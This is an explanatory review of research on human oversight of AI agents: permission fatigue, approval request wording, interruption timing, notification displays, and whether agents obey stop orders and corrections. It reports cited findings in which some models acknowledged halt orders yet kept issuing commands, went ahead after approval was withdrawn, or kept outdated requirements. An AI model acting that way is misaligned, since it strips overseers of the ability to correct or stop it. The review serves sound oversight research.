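Fatigue, habit and unhelpful wording can all lead someone to approve a dangerous action, and each has a different remedy. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they make permission decisions, then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

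One interviewee said that reading and answering every request "really is exhausting". Another worried about permissions at first, but said that the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A break might relieve the first interviewee's apparent fatigue, but the second's indifference sounds like habit and would probably return with the next familiar request.

These are volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because someone may click "allow" forty times just to get on with their work. A system that learns from those clicks would learn a tired user's habits rather than what they want.

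Records of real reviews show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

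Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule this out. Planting errors would show whether the reviewers' trust is well founded, because if it is, they should still catch most of the errors.

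Even an alert reviewer can't judge a request that doesn't explain what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases.

In 31 reports, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command rather than its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In another case, the user had asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The description "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' in the file foo" would have been much easier to check.

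*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 21 commercial and other production systems and found that most approval requests show a bare command on a single line. Summaries of file changes and plans give people more information, but the systems rarely use them for individual commands.

A larger group of the filesystem reports, 80 of the 290, involved users who had approved everything automatically and so saw no requests. The reports don't measure how common this is, since people seldom post when nothing goes wrong, but most laboratory tests miss the problem entirely because participants can't turn the requests off. If people catch 60% of dangerous actions when asked but turn off the requests in a quarter of sessions, they catch only 45% overall, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session.

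### When asking less catches more

If attention runs out, an agent that asks about everything may use it up on harmless actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. Let ℓ be the number of requests that a reviewer has received so far. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to slip. The slope is how much reliability they lose with each further request, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can fall. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by request 45 and stays at 20% from request 65 onwards.

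Suppose an agent performs 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. One version asks a person to approve every action. Another asks only about 40 actions picked by an automatic screen, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones.

| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | 10 | 9 |
| Average chance of catching each one | 0.56 | 0.94 |
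| Dangerous actions caught | 5.6 | 8.5 |

Asking selectively lets one dangerous action run without review, but it catches about three more overall.

The advantage depends on how well the screen picks out dangerous actions. If it picked 40 actions at random, the reviewer would see 4 dangerous ones and catch 3.8, fewer than by reviewing everything. The 40 requests have to include at least 6 of the 10 dangerous actions to do better than reviewing everything. If the screen is no better than chance, asking about more actions always catches more dangerous ones in this model, because even a tired reviewer catches some.

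Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with a language model scoring the risk of each one:

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share is high partly because Turan chose difficult cases and labelled two thirds of the actions dangerous. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are harmless, a good screen could flag far fewer for approval.

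None of these results come from observing people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and its numbers, and was the only person to label the actions. The paper's estimate of how much reviewers disagree about risk comes from three language models playing different characters. Turan acknowledges all this and proposes a human study to measure the curve.

The most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. Suppose they catch 17% during the first 50 requests and 5% after that. In the example above, they would catch 1.1 of the 10 dangerous actions when asked about every action and 1.5 when asked about only 40. Asking selectively would still be better, but more than eight dangerous actions would get through either way. For reviewers like these, making each request easier to understand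 could help far more than reducing the number of requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

One group had to approve or block each of the 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the seven extra actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. For a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It allowed eight harmless ones and left the other 10, including all seven extra ones, for people to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the extra actions, and 96.9% of the required ones went ahead. Screening therefore cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but it didn't make people noticeably better at blocking the extra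 actions. The groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the difference in blocking could easily be chance.

This doesn't contradict the model, because 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. It does show that people can do much better than 13.6% when a request describes the action in plain language. The comparison is loose, because people may have wanted some of the extra actions. In the group that was asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but posed little danger.

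A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received only 10.9 requests on average, but approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people automatically review more carefully when they get fewer requests.

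### How to test a long run of requests

To measure how fatigue affects the catch rate, testers can give each participant one dangerous request at a randomly chosen position, such as 5th, 25th, 50th or 100th. Everyone should do the same tasks and continue to the end, so that people who click quickly aren't overrepresented in the later groups. About 100 people at each position would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%, but detecting smaller differences would require many more people.

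Each session should also include some unusual but harmless requests, at matching positions, to show whether people have become worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve.

Another comparison can help separate fatigue from habit. Halfway through, some participants take a 15-minute break, some start seeing requests that look different, and the rest continue as before. If the break restores the catch rate, the agent should probably ask less often or at better moments. If only the new appearance helps, the requests have become too familiar, and the improvement may not last. If people miss most dangerous requests from the start and neither change helps, the wording is a more likely cause, and testers should try requests that state the effect of each action.

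Testers should let some participants turn off the approval requests, as they could in the real product, and count how many do. They should also include people who have used the agent for months, because a new user who still reads the 50th request carefully in a single session may later get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

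## When an agent should interrupt the person, and how

An agent that asks less often takes up less of the user's attention, but the user may catch mistakes later. Suppose an agent booking museum tickets wrongly picks Sunday in the calendar. If the user doesn't check until the payment screen, the agent has to redo every step after the calendar. If the agent had stopped after each step, an attentive user would have caught the mistake at once, but checking every step would have taken about as much effort as booking the tickets by hand.

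### A model of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate which checks would save the most time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip, and seven disliked checking only at the end.

When something had gone wrong, people mostly followed the same cycle. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirming), went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error (diagnosing), told the agent what to change (correcting), and waited while it repeated the work from that step on (redoing). Diagnosing can be slow because the agent's list of actions may be wrong. In one travel task, the list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th.

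The model's inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time that each part of the cycle takes. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i, m) + correct(m) + redo(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all of those steps are right, in which case the user carries on from step j. F(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m. If it is, the user inspects the steps from i + 1 to m, tells the agent how to fix step m, waits while it redoes steps m to j, and carries on from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. V is the expected remaining time if the user chooses the best later checks, so V(j) is the smallest value of T[j, k] over all possible next checks k.

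A computer can solve this by starting at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and working backwards. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time no matter when the user checks. The time spent on corrections doesn't affect the choice of checks either, because the user has to correct every error sooner or later.

### A ten-step example

Suppose that a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Confirming takes the user 20 seconds, inspecting one step takes 5 seconds, and redoing one step takes the agent 10 seconds. Without the time for typing corrections, the expected times in seconds are:

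| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 222 | 6 | 11 | 239 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 62 | 15 | 33 | 110 |
| Only after step 10 | 42 | 23 | 61 | 126 |

If the first error in a 10-step task is at step 3, a user who checks only at the end spends 15 seconds inspecting steps 1 to 3, then waits 80 seconds while the agent redoes steps 3 to 10. A user who checks after step 5 spends the same time inspecting but waits only 30 seconds, while the agent redoes steps 3 to 5.

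Checking after steps 5 and 10 is the best fixed schedule here. The full model also reschedules the later checks after a correction, which reduces the total to 108 seconds, 14% less than checking only at the end. This total excludes the agent's first run, which takes 100 seconds under every schedule. With that run included, the whole task is only about 8% shorter.

The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If it gets 99% of steps right, checking only at the end takes about 30 seconds and checking twice takes about 47, so the extra check is no longer worth the time.

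In the model, people recognise every error when they check. Earlier sections give good reason to doubt this. In the example, 65% of first runs contain an error. If the user checks only at the end and catches 60% of faulty runs, they accept a wrong result in 26% of first runs. A second check would give them another chance to catch the error, but the model leaves out this benefit. It also counts a mistaken payment as a few seconds of extra work. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

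### Testing the model with people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the checks the model recommended and once with a check only at the end. The agent made the same kind of error at the same point both times. Everyone also did one task in which the agent made no error.

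The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks helped most when the error came early, saving about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late.

Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average with the model's checks, because people had fewer new steps to consider. The ten-step example assumes every confirmation takes the same time, so it probably understates the benefit of checking halfway.

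However, the study doesn't show that people need a model to choose the checks, since a simple check halfway through might have worked just as well. Six of the seven tasks contained an error, so participants had reason to look carefully. The published results don't include the number of errors they missed. Participants also had no other work, so the study couldn't measure how much a check disrupts someone who is busy.

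How much an interruption burdens the person depends on the question as well as the moment. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limits how many optional questions an agent may ask and scores how much attention each one takes. Each question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. Human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and when they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this score 75% of the time.

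When agents in customer-service tasks were limited to one to three questions, they used 36% to 73% less of the customer's attention and kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. Language models played the customers, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond. The limit didn't apply to confirmations that the task required, such as approving a payment, so the results are only about clarifying questions.

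### When the person is doing something else

People often leave an agent running and turn to other work. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a display for this situation with 30 people. The participants' main job was two-digit arithmetic, which they did while an agent copied students' scores from a table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers instructed the agent to put two random errors into each column after filling it.

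The display, also called Sidekick, is a small window that stays on top of the person's other work. It shows a one-sentence summary and a thumbnail of the agent's screen. After each action, a second AI model compares screenshots from before and after to judge whether the action worked. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick also pauses the agent. When the person comes back to the agent, Sidekick replays the agent's actions with a spoken or written summary and keeps the agent paused during the replay.

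Each person did eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both jobs alone in two sessions and followed the agent through an ordinary chat window in another two. Two more sessions added a small window with text summaries that never changed colour, and the other two used Sidekick. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, while each arithmetic answer earned or lost 1.

| | Working alone | Chat | Chat and text summaries | Sidekick |
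|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Reported workload | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

With Sidekick, people scored significantly higher than alone or with the text summaries. Sidekick's 14-point lead over chat could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but its gain on the spreadsheet was significant against both text displays. Neither arithmetic scores nor the time people spent watching the agent differed significantly among the three displays.

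The text summaries did no better than chat, and not significantly better than working alone. One participant said that the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". A display that always looks reassuring may be worse than none if people take it as a sign that they needn't check.

The size of Sidekick's advantage depends on the scoring. Replacing a wrong entry with a correct one is worth 15 points, so making 1.2 fewer errors accounts for about 18 of the roughly 20 points that Sidekick gained over chat on the spreadsheet. If the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 12, the same reduction would account for only about 7 points.

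It is also unclear which feature helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two planted errors in a row weren't enough to turn the window yellow. The colours probably showed when the agent was stuck, while the replay and thumbnails may have helped people find wrong scores. A tester would have to remove one feature at a time to separate these effects.

Automatic pausing has a similar gap. It stops an agent that keeps clicking a button that doesn't work, but an agent that buys tickets for the wrong day may never trigger it. Even if the software recognised every mistake, a pause after nine failures would come too late if any of them couldn't be undone.

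### Choosing the moment

Sidekick's window mostly lets people decide when to look, but an agent that needs an answer may have to send a notification. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) examined how the timing of notifications affects people, though it predates AI agents like these.

Researchers first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks many viewers agreed on, such as just after someone corrects a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while someone is typing the correction.

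Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. During most tasks, a pop-up filled the screen with the start of a news story, and they had to choose a title for the story. Annoyance was 56% higher when pop-ups appeared at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best ones, and frustration was 49% higher. People also felt that the well-timed pop-ups showed more respect for their work.

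But timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took or how quickly people returned to it. The software recorded times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small delays. The best moments also weren't significantly better than random ones on most ratings, perhaps because there were so few participants.

The resumption lag is the time someone needs to resume a task after an interruption. They spend part of it remembering what they were about to do. A short warning can reduce the lag if people can still see their unfinished work and prepare to leave it. An agent could therefore show a small icon a few seconds before opening the full request, or mark the sentence the user was editing.

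Other experiments have found greater disruption. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on talking assistants in cars, summarises earlier findings that interrupting people during an activity can lead to more errors and longer completion times than waiting for a break. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) notes that interruptions can be harmful or beneficial, depending on their features. A team can't assume that the disruption measured with news pop-ups will apply to its own approval requests.

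The best time to interrupt for the sake of the task may not suit the person. The confirmation model might place a check after step 5, when the user is in the middle of writing a sentence. If the agent can wait safely, holding the request for a minute does little harm. But if museum tickets are about to sell out, waiting may mean missing them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes earlier work by Horvitz that weighs together how important the message is, how long it would otherwise wait, what the person is attending to, and how much an interruption would disrupt them.

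### Short waits

Many agents now finish a request in a minute or two, which leaves people little time for anything else. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though this felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work, which sometimes absorbed them for longer than they intended.

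Pu and colleagues suggest that people waiting for an agent keep part of their attention on it in case it finishes, gets stuck or asks a question. The usual account of interruptions instead treats leaving a task and returning to it as two separate events. Measuring only how quickly someone returns would miss the harm from divided attention while waiting.

Sidecar is a side chat in which people can discuss the task and see decisions the agent has made, such as a formula it chose. Sixteen people tried it while making videos or building small web tools. The median wait for the agent was just over a minute. People spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, compared with 35% when they didn't.

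People felt their attention was less divided, with a median rating of 3 instead of 6 on a seven-point scale, but their rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, but the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show what share of mistakes people caught. Staying near the agent also isn't always an advantage, especially if the person has more important work elsewhere.

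### Requests from several agents

A person running several agents also has to notice which one needs help. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but developers missed these signals most consistently. They sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer all along.

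Long and colleagues built a dashboard with a card for each agent, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs attention. The tool also helps developers divide up the work and keeps records of each session. In a study, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. But it didn't significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they felt at redirecting the agents, so showing people which agent needs attention may not help them judge its work.

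*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that when several agents are waiting, answering the most urgent one first can be a mistake. In its model, each agent can search for missing information, ask a person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person can answer one question per period, and delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry penalties.

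One of their examples has three agents that can do nothing more until they get an answer:

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance of finding the answer by searching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, answering A first is best, with an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, answering B first is better (7.36 instead of 7.65), because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to help C next. No ranking based on scoring each agent separately can be right in both cases.

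The model also gives a simple formula for the cost of sharing one person. Suppose two agents can get their answers only from the person and have no other work left. If w₁ and w₂ are their costs of delay per period, and a is the chance that the person is available in any period, sharing the person adds:

extra cost = min(w₁, w₂) / a

If the costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

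An agent should sometimes ask a question while it still has other useful work to do, because the person can answer as it works. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. A team that judges agents only by how rarely they ask could therefore penalise sensible questions.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues' scheduling method cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. But the simulated person always answered correctly, and no real people took part. In practice, someone switching between three agents may answer quickly because they have confused one task with another.

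*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers a design for the same problem. Each background task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades when the task needs nothing from the user and opens into a card with a few controls. Questions stay attached to their task until the user reads or dismisses them. Jin and colleagues point out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent request, while giving one task priority makes the others easier to overlook. They built a prototype but haven't tested it with users, so we don't yet know whether people notice a faded label in time.

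### A test of notifications

None of the four experiments in the table shows how notifications affect both the errors people catch and the other work they are doing:

| Study | What it compared | Errors caught | Urgent requests missed | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Checks during the task or only at the end | Not reported | Not tested | None assigned |
| Adamczyk and Bailey | Moments for a pop-up | No planted errors | Not tested, as every pop-up filled the screen | Time taken and people's own ratings |
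| Chang and colleagues | Three displays and working alone | Number of errors, but no catch rate | Not reported | Arithmetic score |
| Pu and colleagues | With and without a side chat | No planted errors | Not tested | Time on other tabs, but not what people achieved there |

To measure these together, a tester could have people correct a long document while three agents book a hotel, a restaurant and museum tickets, and ask them to approve the bookings. Some requests would contain a planted error, such as the wrong day. Others would be urgent because the seller will hold the booking for only two minutes, and a few of the urgent requests would also contain an error.

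The test varies the timing, form and number of notifications. They appear either immediately or when the person reaches the end of the paragraph they are correcting. They are either a coloured icon at the edge of the screen or a pop-up with a sound. The agents send either approval requests alone or many progress messages as well, such as "Found the museum's website". The progress messages need no answer, so they increase the number of notifications without making errors rarer among the approval requests, since rarer errors could themselves lower the catch rate.

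This gives eight combinations. With 20 people in each, the tester can compare 80 people who got pop-ups with 80 who got icons, and do the same for timing and number. If each person sees one planted error, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 62%. Detecting smaller differences, or whether pop-ups work better at certain moments, would take more people.

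Testers should measure the response delay from the moment the agent needs an answer, so that it includes any time the notification was held back. They should count requests that people never answer as slower than every answered request. If they left them out, a notification that most people overlooked could appear to get very fast responses.

An urgent request counts as missed if the deadline passes without an answer, but a quick answer can also be wrong. Suppose people answer 95% of urgent pop-ups in time and catch 40% of the errors in those they answer. With icons, they answer 75% in time and catch 60%. They catch 38% of all urgent errors in time with pop-ups and 45% with icons, but they miss five times as many requests with icons. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to lose a booking or to pay for a wrong one. The tester should also count how many sound requests people reject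 with pop-ups and with icons.

To measure the effect on people's other work, the tester compares each person's speed and accuracy on the document with and without agents running. The tester also records the resumption lag, which is the time from each answer to the next edit, in fractions of a second. Another session in which people make the bookings themselves would show whether the agents save any time once supervision time is counted.

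Some planted errors should occur while every icon is green. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely if they also watch its output and step in when needed. People who rely on coloured icons may similarly check less when every icon is green. Suppose that icons raise the share of errors people catch from 40% to 70% when an error triggers a warning, but lower it from 40% to 20% when it doesn't. The icons then help people catch more errors overall only if more than 40% of the agent's errors trigger a warning.

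## Whether the agent follows a correction

Suppose a user notices that an agent is about to buy museum tickets for Sunday and types "Saturday, not Sunday". The user will still get the wrong tickets if the agent ignores the message, misreads it or applies only part of it.

Testers can send such a correction themselves at a chosen moment and check whether the agent:

- stops promptly, before it pays for Sunday
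- drops its outdated assumption, so that it books Saturday at the second museum too
- reconciles the work it has already done, by taking the Sunday tickets out of the basket
- respects the refusal, and doesn't buy the same Sunday tickets from a reseller

### Getting the agent to stop

An agent can acknowledge an order to stop and still carry on. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents checking a server's health to halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now, didn't stop in any of 40 runs. When the order came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still issued about 2.5 more commands on average. When it came inside the output of a command, they never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped 80% of the time.

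Newer models seem much better at following corrections, provided that the corrections reach them. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), agents were allowed to make a change only while the owner's approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew approval or changed a condition partway through. Without a notice, a Claude Sonnet model went ahead in 30 runs and a GPT model in 25. With one, Sonnet never went ahead, the GPT model did so once, and the open-weight models Gemma and Qwen did so in 10 and 15 runs, respectively.

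Some agents were not told that approval had been withdrawn but had a tool for checking whether it still stood. The GPT model usually checked, and went ahead in only 2 runs. Sonnet checked less often and went ahead in 22. Withdrawing a permission in a settings menu may therefore have less effect than telling the agent directly, so testers should try both.

Even an obedient agent may read a correction too late. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message typed during a task waits until the running tool calls finish, while an interruption discards the rest of the agent's turn. If the running call is a payment, the agent reads "Saturday, not Sunday" only after making the purchase. An interruption may also come too late. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credentials doesn't cancel a request the agent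 has already sent to another service. Testers should therefore send corrections just before, during and just after an important action, and check with the service whether the action went through.

A stop button is most reliable when it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam also tried software that ended the agent's run as soon as the halt signal appeared, and it worked in all 120 runs across six models.

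### An experiment with interrupted web agents

Software can force an agent to stop, but the agent has to work out what a change of instructions implies. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark that uses working copies of five kinds of website, including an online shop, a forum and a map.

A language model rewrote each task as a first request and a later message, in three ways:

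- **Addition:** the first request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision:** the first request contains a wrong detail, and the message corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra requirement, and the message withdraws it.

Together, the request and the message always meant the same as the original task, so the benchmark's existing checks still worked. The researchers also reviewed the messages by hand to make sure the right result depended on them.

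Each agent first carried out the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. As a matched comparison, they also scored the uninterrupted run against the final request, although the agent had not received the message in that run.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended in the right result, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for the matched uninterrupted runs.

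| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models made some use of the messages, but even the best got only about half of the tasks right. The matched runs show only what happens without the message, so they don't show how many of the failures were due to the interruption. Some tasks may have been too hard for these agents even with the full request from the start, so a tester should also run the tasks that way. An agent that succeeds on 54% of tasks after a correction handles corrections well if it succeeds on 60% with the full request, but badly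 if it succeeds on 90%.

Retractions misleadingly appear about as easy as additions and revisions, because uninterrupted runs got the right result in 20% of the retraction tasks without the supposedly essential message. Among the runs that failed without the message, receiving it led to success in 23% of cases for retractions, compared with 31% for additions and 32% for revisions. This is only weak evidence that agents find it hard to drop a requirement, because the remaining retraction tasks may have been harder.

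The message sometimes seemed to make the agent fail. Across the six models, the agent satisfied the final request of a retraction task in 203 uninterrupted runs, but it failed in 45 (22%) of the matching interrupted runs. For additions and revisions, it failed in 19% of the matching runs. The message may have confused the agent, but agents also vary from run to run, and a single run of each kind isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

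### The cost of recovering

Zou and colleagues also measured how much work the agents did. With additions, the average number of actions per task hardly changed, from 1.0 fewer to 0.8 more. All six models generated more text, by between 38 and 1,699 tokens (word fragments) per task. With retractions, every model took fewer actions on average when it got the message, perhaps because it could stop looking for something that met the extra requirement.

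Most of the agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the message, and the success rate then levelled off. On these tasks, a user who has waited much longer than that should probably take over or start again.

Late messages didn't hurt every model. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message arrived a fifth of the way through and 57% when it arrived four fifths of the way through, while Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late interruptions. But the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four message positions, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

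In another test, the researchers spread the changes over three messages. Opus then succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 52% to 55% when it got everything in one message. Haiku and Sonnet did about as well either way. A user who notices three problems may sometimes get better results by describing them together.

These models are about a year old, so the success rates are out of date. The messages were also clearer than many real ones. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a project's README file, its introductory text. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. This correction contains no new information, so the agent has to infer what it did wrong.

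### A retraction that arrives late

In one of Zou and colleagues' tasks, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent received this instruction but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route.

Retracting a requirement can leave more of the old plan in place. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest Saturday tickets for three people, including a guided tour. The tour runs only at 11 a.m., when entry costs $25 per person, and the tour adds $10 per person. The agent puts three entry tickets and three tour places in the basket, for a total of $105. The user then writes, "We don't need the tour after all."

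Entry at 3 p.m. costs only $18, and the agent had chosen 11 a.m. just because of the tour. The basket should now contain three tickets for 3 p.m.

| What the agent does | What it buys | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the message but changes nothing | Three 11 a.m. tickets with tours | $105 |
| Removes only the tour | Three 11 a.m. tickets | $75 |
| Adds the new tickets but keeps the old ones | Three 11 a.m. tickets with tours and three 3 p.m. tickets | $159 |
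| Drops the requirement for Saturday too | Three cheaper tickets for Tuesday | $45 |
| Follows the retraction correctly | Three 3 p.m. tickets for Saturday | $54 |

A check that only looks for a tour in the basket would pass the $75 and $45 purchases as well as the right one. The tester should instead compare the whole basket with the one a correct run would produce. If the agent has already paid, the test also depends on whether the museum gives refunds.

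Old requirements can also survive in an agent's notes. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), seven models continued conversations in which the user had withdrawn or changed a rule. They followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers also inserted an outdated list of active rules, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases. With an updated list, they never did. Many agents keep a written plan or memory, so testers should check whether a correction changes it. Otherwise, the agent may later return to the old requirement.

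### Resuming after an interruption

An agent may stop at the right moment when interrupted but then forget what it was doing. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma et al., 2026) tested 27 configurations of voice models on 428 interruptions in synthetic customer-service calls. Each test began just after the interruption, so it measured only what the agent said next. In one example, the user corrects an email address when the agent is about to send a summary. A good response accepts the new address and returns to the summary, while in a poor one the agent accepts the address but forgets the summary.

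Language models judged whether each response moved the task forward and whether it met every criterion for a good recovery. GPT Realtime 2 was best at moving the task forward, with judges preferring its response to a reference model's 73% of the time. It met every recovery criterion in only 62% of cases, compared with 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest rate. The test included only 25 corrections, and pass rates on these ranged from 28% to 76%.

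Whether an agent resumes its task also depends on the kind of interruption. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), five voice agents returned to an unfinished report in 74% of cases after the user paused them, but in only 49% after the user asked a question. An agent can also recover well in conversation without making the correction, for example by confirming the new email address and still sending the summary to the old one. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that stopping the speech, recovering the conversation and cancelling the underlying action are separate outcomes.

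### Replaying a run to see whether an intervention helped

An agent that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded without it. Canale and Soulis (2026) address this in *ReplayRCA* by replaying the same run with and without the intervention. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock records. The researchers can restore the shop to any earlier state, replace one action, and let the agent continue from there.

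They run each version five times and calculate:

repair = share of runs that succeed with the replacement action − share that succeed with the original action

The second share is needed as a control because restarting failed runs at a random step, without changing the action, led to success 28% of the time. Without this control, an intervention that did nothing could get credit for those successes.

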